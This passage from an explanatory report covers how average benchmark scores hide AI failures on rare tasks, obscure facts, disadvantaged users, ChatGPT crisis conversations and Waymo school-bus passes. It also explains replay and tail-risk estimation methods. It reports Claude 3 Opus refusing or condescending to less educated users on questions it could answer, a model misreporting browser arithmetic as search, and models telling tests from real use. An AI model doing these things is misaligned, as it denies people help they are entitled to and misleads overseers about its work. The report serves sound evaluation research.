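The ranking of models by overall score may not hold on a rare subset either. Across the eight X-ray models that Li and colleagues tested, the share of small collapsed lungs with a tube that each model found has a rank correlation of 0.71 with its overall score, close to Epoch AI's figure. For untreated cases, which have no tube, the correlation is about −0.2, and Ark+, the model with the best overall score, came seventh. The scores on untreated cases are noisy and there are only eight models, so the true correlation might well be positive. Still, the overall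 scores would have been little help in choosing a model to spot these cases.

Epoch AI also warns that its correlations rest on few models, possibly as few as five for some pairs of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Chance can't explain a median of 0.73 across many pairs, but it makes the figure for any one pair unreliable.

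A wide range of release dates also raises the correlations. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Such a correlation is much less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month.

Correlation becomes more useful once testers have scored several models on the rare slice itself. If models averaging 70% and 90% score 20% and 60% on the slice, testers might expect a new model averaging 80% to score about 40% on it. That estimate could save some testing.

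### Finding the slice

Before testers can score a slice, they have to name it and identify the items that belong to it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List subgroups in advance | Experts decide which subgroups matter and label them | They may leave out an important one |
| Review mistakes | An expert looks for patterns in the errors | Rare patterns are easy to miss |
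| Cluster the results | A program groups similar items and compares error rates | Important subgroups may not form separate clusters |

The radiologist found the problem with drains by reviewing mistakes, but a simple clustering program would also have given a useful hint. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the program's high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in its low-error cluster. On the limb X-rays, the program failed to separate images with and without metal hardware (29% and 26%).

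*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering can also miss errors because of how models are trained. These programs look for clusters in the model's own representation of the data, but training encourages the model to ignore details that shouldn't affect its answer, such as differences between scanners. If one scanner's images cause errors, those images may therefore not stand out.

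Testers could instead split results by details already on file, such as age or sex. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the details developers have don't always capture the failures that matter to doctors. CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, doesn't record whether a patient has a drain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a separate model to detect drains and kept only the images on which it was most confident. Only 60 images were available to test that model, and its AUC was 0.84, so the selected set contained errors.

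Testers also can't try every possible slice, because ten yes-or-no details about each item produce 1,024 combinations, more than the number of items in many benchmarks. None of the three methods can find a slice that has no items in the test.

### Small slices give noisy scores

When a slice has few items, luck has a large effect on its score. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

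margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that gets 80% of items right, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way with 20 items, 8 with 100 and 2.5 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Some published subscores are based on far too few questions to support a conclusion. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that a smaller Qwen3 model beat a larger one on two college physics topics, although it did worse overall. It scored 71.4% against 57.1% on special relativity and 83.3% against 66.7% on electromagnetism. But there were only 14 questions on relativity and six on electromagnetism. The smaller model got two more questions right on the first and one more on the second, which could easily be luck.

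A large test can include very few examples of a rare condition. Pedersen and colleagues split a second set of X-rays by make of scanner. One scanner had produced nearly 11,000 of the test images, but only four of them showed a collapsed lung, too few to calculate a margin of error. Li and colleagues had 138 small collapsed lungs without a tube, spread over five rounds of testing, or about 28 per round. MedImageInsights scored 50.0% on these cases, with a 95% interval from 28.6% to 64.0%. The gap between 50.0% and 96.7% is far too large to be noise, but smaller differences between models on these cases mean little.

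Searching for the worst slice makes the problem more serious. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right, and testers split 1,000 questions into 50 slices of 20. There is about an 80% chance that at least one slice scores 60% or lower, even though the model is equally good at all of them. A tester who reports only that slice would be mistaking chance for a weakness. The usual safeguard is to test the model again on new questions from the same slice.

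A precise score for a rare slice also requires new items. Measuring a success rate near 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 items. If the slice makes up one request in 1,000, a random sample would need about 250,000 requests to include that many. Writing or collecting the items on purpose usually takes less work, and it lets researchers run experiments that change one thing at a time, such as who is asking.

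## Controlled experiments on rare tasks and disadvantaged users

A low score on a rare kind of task doesn't show that rarity caused it, because the task may also be harder. The IFS economists had a similar problem with cheap groceries, so they used a fall in the pound that raised the cost of imports but not of British produce. AI researchers can isolate a cause more easily, by writing two versions of a task that differ in little except how common they are, or by asking the same question on behalf of two different people.

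Models from 2023 could get most answers right on a common task and almost none on a rare one, even when only rarity differed. The effect is weaker in models that reason before they answer, but it was still present when researchers last isolated it. A model's answer can also depend on who seems to be asking, though how much varies greatly between models.

### Common and rare versions of one task

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore expected models to do better at tasks that appear often in that text than at rarer ones, even when the rarer tasks are no more complex. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

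Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Three of the 25 possible shifts are much more common than the rest. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% for every other shift. A shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3, so complexity can't explain the difference.

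GPT-4 showed the same pattern on other tasks:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
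| Translate into Pig Latin, which adds "ay" to words | 39% | Use an invented version that adds "uv" | 13% |

McCoy and colleagues tested whether sorting in reverse is simply harder by having GPT-4 sort numbers. They chose numbers because ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often in web text, whereas alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 got 82% right in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

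GPT-4's wrong answers could be hard to spot. For a sentence encoded with a shift of 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Even with the common shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 51% for ordinary sentences to 13% for jumbled ones, perhaps because it tended to produce plausible sentences.

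In most of these tests, GPT-4 had to answer without working through the steps first. The rare versions were harder for it, but the results don't show that it couldn't do them.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated five comparisons with a preview of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions.

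However, o1 got nearly everything right, so any gap could only be small. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the hidden sentences were unusual, it decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift of 12.

Rare tasks could also require longer reasoning. On the letter-joining task, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it generated far more text while reasoning about the second letters. Ciphers showed the same difference in text length, but the other three tasks did not. A benchmark that records only whether answers are right would miss the extra time or money users spend on longer reasoning.

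Better instructions can help too. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating instructions, which improved decoding most for uncommon shifts. This may be because the instructions explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. That would suggest that models have the skills to decode uncommon shifts but don't reliably combine them without such instructions.

A newer test of rarity produced much larger gaps, but it doesn't isolate the cause as well. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 programming problems in Python and in five obscure languages. The models received full documentation for each obscure language. In some runs they also saw solved examples or could revise their programs after seeing the errors.

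The table gives the best score that any model achieved by any method, along with the number of projects labelled with each language on the code-sharing site GitHub:

| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

These languages are deliberately strange. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that this design adds to the difficulty, so the drop from 100% to 11% reflects both the languages' rarity and their complexity.

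Among the five obscure languages, rarity predicts the scores poorly. Whitespace appears in more projects than Befunge-98, yet no model solved any of the problems in Whitespace. The rank correlation between the number of projects and the best score is only about 0.1, although five languages are too few to draw a firm conclusion. A cleaner experiment would change only Python's vocabulary, much as McCoy and colleagues changed only the size of the shift. All five models had come out by March 2026, so the best current ones may do considerably better.

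### Obscure facts

Facts, like tasks, can be rare. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more of these documents, and the paper found evidence that the link was causal. It estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

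That forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the preceding text from the page and asked for the missing name or date. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it in four ways without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but often couldn't recall them.

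The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of pages. The recall figures cover only facts the model had stored.

| | Popular pages | Obscure pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Recalled without reasoning first | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

The contrast between storage and recall comes partly from the scoring rules. A fact counted as stored if the model usually succeeded at either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it usually answered all four questions correctly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test for a popular fact and an 80% chance for an obscure one, and the results are independent. It would pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time for the popular fact and 96% for the obscure one, a gap of 3 points. It would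 pass all four tests 66% and 41% of the time, a gap of 25 points.

Real results aren't independent, so the distortion is probably smaller than that. There is also better evidence that the models had stored the facts. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but not recalled, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored.

Obscure subjects might also attract harder questions. *CommonWhy* (2026) addresses this by using the same patterns of reasoning for well-known and little-known subjects. Every model it tested did worse on the little-known ones.

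A model can recall less about obscure subjects without making a larger share of false statements about them. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4's recall was 24% for the least popular subjects and 39% for the most popular, but its precision, the share of its statements that were right, hardly changed (76% and 79%). DeepSeek V3.2 had both lower recall and lower precision on obscure subjects. Llama 4 Scout's recall was below 10% at every level of popularity, so a small gap between popular and obscure subjects can also mean that a model does badly on both.

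A famous subject can have obscure facts about it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77, across 78 questions, between a subject's Wikipedia page views and how well models recognised it. But models were generally better at naming an institution than at giving its founding year, and the institution's prominence helped much less with the year.

The best models now rarely fail completely on questions about obscure facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used 1,094 questions about obscure subjects, each with more than one documented answer. The three strongest models gave none of the documented answers to only 2% to 3% of the questions, but gave some and not all of them to 45% to 47%. These models would score about 97% on a benchmark that accepts any correct answer and about 50% on one that requires every answer.

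### What search can add

A model with a search tool can look up an obscure fact instead of recalling it. The 2022 study of training documents found that giving models relevant text made them less dependent on their training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used the popularity of a question's subject to decide whether the model should look up the answer.

It is less clear how much of the gap remains when a current model can search the web. Calderon and colleagues tested recall without outside tools, so the 12.5-point gap they found may overstate the problem for people whose chatbot searches automatically. Search is unlikely to close the gap entirely, because obscure subjects have fewer pages to find. *When Not to Trust Language Models* also cites earlier work in which models ignored the text they were given and relied on memory.

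Search is also of little use for the shift ciphers, where the difficulty lies in carrying out the steps.

### The same question from different people

A model can serve a person badly even when the question is common and the model is able to answer it correctly. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models the same multiple-choice questions and changed only who appeared to be asking.

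The researchers used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 science questions from SciQ. They put a short bio of the user before each question. One bio described a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, and another described a man from a Russian village who liked fishing, had little schooling and wrote in imperfect English. They also asked every question with no bio.

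On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no bio. These bios differed in many ways at once, though. A more careful comparison used pairs with the same hobbies and very similar wording, which differed in education. The table shows accuracy on SciQ:

| Model | No bio | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
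|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude 3 Opus performed far worse for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else. GPT-4 showed no significant difference between these users, although its accuracy fell by two or three points with another set of less educated bios. Llama 3 did worse with every bio than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, it did best of all for the less educated Iranian. The presence of a bio seems to have affected Llama 3's performance more than the bio's content did.

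The evidence of a penalty for disadvantaged users is strong for one model and weak or mixed for the other two. With no bio, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 scored less than a point apart, so a standard benchmark would not have shown the difference in how they respond to disadvantaged users. Reweighting the questions wouldn't help, because ordinary test questions don't describe the person asking.

Claude lost some marks by refusing to answer. Across both sets of questions, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.8% from educated foreign users and 3.6% when given no bio. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreign users no more often than they refused when given no bio.

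Claude wouldn't tell the Russian villager which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but it answered "nuclear" when the prompt included no user bio. It also declined to answer a question about ovulation, partly because the topic was unrelated to his interests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of the refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for educated users.

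### Would real users get the same treatment?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that their set-up is unusual, since few people introduce themselves at length before asking a science question. They also say that the bios, many of them written by a language model, may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect.

The set-up is less artificial for chatbots that remember users, because stored details can reach the model along with each new question. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave 15 models stored user profiles and tested how well they understood emotions, not their factual knowledge. Results changed significantly for 11 of them, nearly always for the worse. Several of the stronger models performed markedly differently with profiles of wealthy, well-connected users than with profiles of people facing hardship.

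People also reveal their background through the way they write. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the two kinds of signal. They asked two small models to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia. In some prompts the user stated his race or nationality, while in others the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore. One model, Qwen 3, never refused. The other, Gemma 3, often failed to complete the sentence and asked for the full prompt, or avoided the task in some other way:

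| What the prompt revealed | Share of prompts that Gemma 3 evaded |
|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 28% |
| User says he is white or Singaporean (average) | 19% |
| Instruction in African American English | 5% |
| Instruction in standard English, no identity stated | 4% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 1% |

Haq and Saldías attribute the pattern to safety training that makes models react to explicit mentions of identity. But only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals on policy grounds. The rest look more like confusion about a sentence fragment, and any introduction made it more common. The gap between the Black user and the others still needs an explanation, because those prompts differed by a single word.

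An experiment with stated identities therefore can't replace one with dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the same point in its title. The low rate of evasion also doesn't show that dialect has no effect. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that signs of race, sex and age in a user's writing changed models' answers about medicine, benefits and pay.

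*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) is an experiment on weak English, based on real requests for writing help that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots. A language model translated each request into English several times, at set skill levels from 1 to 4 in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). The researchers then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, and another model marked the replies out of 5.

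One extra level in a single skill was associated with replies that were 0.04 to 0.14 points better. Making a model ten times larger was associated with replies that were about 0.21 points better. Moving from the lowest level to the highest in the most important skill would therefore correspond to an improvement of up to 0.42 points, as much as making the model a hundred times larger.

Part of this comes from vague requests rather than weak English. A low level of content means that the request is vague, and a human would probably answer it worse too. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with closely matched meanings, better spelling and vocabulary still went with better replies, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones. The marks are also imprecise, since the marking model's correlation with human judges was 0.55.

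### Newer models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their paper in the proceedings of a major AI conference in March 2026, but it tested models from 2024 or earlier. The closest thing to a replication is *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), which put TruthfulQA questions to Llama 3.3 70B with different user identities, including levels of education.

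Accuracy again varied with the user's identity. The paper also used probes, simple programs that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The probes did about equally well whoever was asking, so the model's knowledge seems to have stayed the same even when its answers changed. Claude 3 Opus likewise had the answers it withheld from the Russian villager.

This supports the original finding in a somewhat newer model, but Llama 3.3 is no longer a leading one. The 2026 experiments on dialect and fluency used newer models but tested different things, so they don't show whether the successors of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus still give less educated users worse answers to factual questions. The three original models differed considerably from one another, so current models may also differ.

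### From cause to scale

An experiment can establish that something has an effect without showing how large that effect is in ordinary use. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected models to struggle, because an effect of rarity can't be seen in a model that gets everything right. Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose countries partly because of patterns they had already noticed in the models' answers. Like Jack Monroe's list of groceries, these cases are good evidence that a problem exists, but not of its typical size.

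The effect on the average also depends on how many people are affected. Claude 3 Opus lost 25.5 points on SciQ when the Iranian user had less education. If 1% of its users had appeared to fit that description and everyone else had been unaffected, its average accuracy would have fallen by only about a quarter of a point. Nobody knows the true share, or how much smaller the loss would be for people who don't resemble the bios.

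To estimate the scale, researchers would need a random sample of the rare tasks people bring to AI models and real conversations with users whose backgrounds are known. They would also need a reliable way to judge the answers, which is harder to find for open-ended requests than for ciphers and multiple-choice questions.

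## Rare failures in deployed systems and how to estimate them

Only records of real use can show how often a rare situation arises, although experiments can show why a model fails in it. OpenAI has published figures on how often people use ChatGPT during a mental health crisis. US school districts and regulators have recorded Waymo's driverless taxis passing stopped school buses. Both situations are so uncommon that failures in them barely change an average, even though a single failure could kill someone.

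### ChatGPT users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates, for each of three problems, the share of users who show possible signs of it in a given week. The last column of the table applies those shares to the more than 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), assuming the shares haven't changed.

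| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people in crisis use it for the same reasons as everyone else.

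A random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT messages would have a 61% chance of containing no sign of suicidal thoughts, and a 90% chance of containing no sign of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT answered every message with signs of suicidal thoughts badly, its average score across all messages would fall by at most 0.05 points.

The estimates are rough because rare conversations are hard to detect. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 of the rest, or about 1,000 harmless messages. Only 8% of its alerts are correct, and it produces about eleven times as many alerts as there are messages showing signs of psychosis. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

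For each problem, OpenAI also built a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, which it chose because models were likely to handle them badly. An automated marker checked whether the replies met OpenAI's guidelines. The table compares an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with the August version:

| Test | August version | October version | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
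|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

If OpenAI picked conversations that the August version had handled badly, selection could explain part of the improvement, just as groceries that are unusually cheap when a study begins tend to rise in price afterwards. The estimates from real use should be less affected by this problem, and they also show large falls.

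However, OpenAI gives only the percentage fall in bad replies in real use, not the failure rate that remains. A fall of 65% could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. That difference matters because more than a million people are affected each week.

Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the October version than from the older GPT-4o, depending on the problem. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, so even experts often differ on whether a reply is good.

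### Newer evidence on ChatGPT

In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates to ChatGPT to address risks that emerge gradually. In August, the company launched a version for teenagers that can alert parents to dangerous conversations.

Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and received no alerts. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters story, reports OpenAI's reply that alerts can take hours to become active and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media, the charity behind the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to be active, and that only accounts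 with weeks of sensitive conversations had triggered them.

A dozen accounts would be plenty if they were independent trials, because alerts that worked nine times in ten would have about a one in a trillion chance of failing twelve times in a row. But a single delay in activation could explain many of the failures, so the accounts that had been linked longest are the best evidence.

Since August 2025, families have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide.

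### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, announced a software recall because its cars had repeatedly failed to stop properly for school buses. While announcing the recall, it cited its overall safety record, claiming "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025).

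Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, when a school bus shows its stop signals. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that a software fault contributed to incidents in which Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025. A week later, Topka (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) emailed Waymo on behalf of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Topka mentioned 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district and asked whether Waymo would stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted.

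In December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles to cover the software update it had already made. The violations continued, and by late January the Austin district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026).

Software wasn't the only cause in one of these cases. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

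In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, that a query is not a finding, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

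Incidents continued after the update, so it didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before an update and 30 in the eight months after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the update, but the monthly rate fell from 6.7 to 3.8. Judging the update would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after it.

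### Why the crash rate missed it

The most direct reason is that passing a bus in this way doesn't count as a crash, so the cars could have done it any number of times without changing their crash rate. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer that none of the incidents involved a collision.

A per-mile rate also dilutes the danger, because cars drive most of their miles nowhere near a stopped school bus:

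injuries per mile = stopped buses met per mile × share passed illegally × injuries per illegal pass

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles, meets 1,000 stopped buses and illegally passes 25 of them. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child, the fleet would cause an average of one such injury every 400 million miles. The illegal passes would barely change its overall injury rate, even though it fails at 2.5% of stopped buses. Counting violations per stopped bus would reveal the problem long before a child was hurt.

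Waymo's claim about pedestrians may therefore be correct and still be of little use to a parent whose child takes the bus. The company also says its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. That may be true as well, since five other drivers passed the bus in Austin. Checking it would require counting how many stopped buses human drivers and Waymo cars meet, and how many each group passes.

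### Replaying real conversations

Developers can look for failures before a release by testing a new model on real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers randomly sampled recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with real use after the release.

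They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before, predicted it 54% of the time.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums and presents this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the replay software and the live system, which should be possible to fix.

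For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall as replaying conversations. Replaying is most useful when a model's behaviour changes.

Replaying real conversations also makes tests harder for models to recognise. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the material from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

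The main limitation for rare failures is sample size. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

The replays also cover only one reply at a time. They can show how a new model answers someone whose distress has built up during a long conversation with the old one, but not whether that distress would have built up with the new model. However, early experiments with several replies didn't improve the forecasts much.

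Finally, the samples exclude temporary chats, business accounts and people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Some users may choose a temporary chat because they want to discuss something sensitive.

### Over-sampling and reweighting

For failures that are too rare for an ordinary replay, Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately including more of the rare conversations and then correcting the results for the oversampling. This lets testers learn more from the same number of conversations.

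Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of conversations as sensitive. Testers review 500 flagged conversations and 500 others, and find serious failures only among the flagged ones:

| Group | Share of real use | Share of sample | Weight | Reviewed | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 25 |
| Others | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

Each group's weight is its share of real use divided by its share of the sample. Without weights, the estimated failure rate would be 25/1,000, or 2.5%, which is far above the rate in real use. With weights, the estimate is (25 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 1,000 = 0.005%, or one conversation in 20,000.

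A random sample of 1,000 conversations would probably have included at most two sensitive ones, and would have had only a 5% chance of containing a serious failure. Over-sampling sensitive conversations lets the testers estimate the failure rate for people in crisis at 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

The estimate for all conversations is much less certain. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 500 unflagged conversations rules out only rates above about 0.6%, which is 120 times the estimate of 0.005%. A single failure in that group would have raised the estimate to about 0.2%. Over-sampling therefore gives a good estimate of the failure rate among flagged conversations, but the overall rate depends heavily on failures the filter misses.

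The same idea works for a single prompt. *Importance sampling* means drawing replies from a source in which failures are more common, then giving each reply this weight:

weight = chance of the reply from the original model / chance of the reply from the other source

Suppose the original model has a one in a million chance of giving a bad reply, and the other source gives the same reply one time in ten. In 1,000 draws, testers should see about 100 bad replies. Each has a weight of 0.00001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Testers sampling from the original model would need about a million draws to see one bad reply.

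*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method for harmful replies. The method works only if the other source also produces the kinds of failure that the original model does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) therefore looks for a source that makes every kind of failure more likely by a similar factor, so that a few replies with huge weights don't dominate the result.

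Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing methods can give biased estimates, or estimates of zero, for the rarest events. An estimate for one prompt also does not measure how many people send prompts like it.

### Publishing the worst result

A company that has enough cases of each type can publish its worst result beside its average. The August version of GPT-5 averaged 51% across OpenAI's three crisis tests, but its lowest score was 27%. The October version averaged 93%, with a lowest score of 91%. A robotaxi company could similarly publish its failure rate per encounter for each type of difficult situation, such as meeting a stopped school bus or an ambulance.

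The average still matters for comparing total harm, and the worst of many small groups may only have been unlucky.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Another approach, described in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), estimates failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that has produced only good replies may still have a small chance of producing a bad one. Researchers can estimate that chance by generating many replies or, for one particular reply, from the probabilities the model gives to the words in it.

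Jones and colleagues measure this chance for each query in a small sample. They look at how it rises among the ten riskiest, and extend the pattern to a much larger number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level of risk that only one query in n reaches. Their formula is equivalent to:

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

The researchers choose the constants c and k to fit the ten riskiest queries. Each tenfold increase in n then shrinks −ln Q(n) by the same proportion. The table shows an invented example:

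| Queries that reach this risk | Chance of a bad reply | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The chance rises from 10⁻⁶ in the first row to 10⁻⁴ in the second, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. In the forecast, it shrinks by a third twice more, to −2.67 and then to −1.78.

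Small risks can also add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by forecasting the highest risk among as many as 90,000 queries. When they used samples of 900 queries to forecast misuse risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their wider set of tests on the highest risk, 72% were that close, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. Some forecasts must therefore have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the forecasts were still off by less than 2 percentage points on average.

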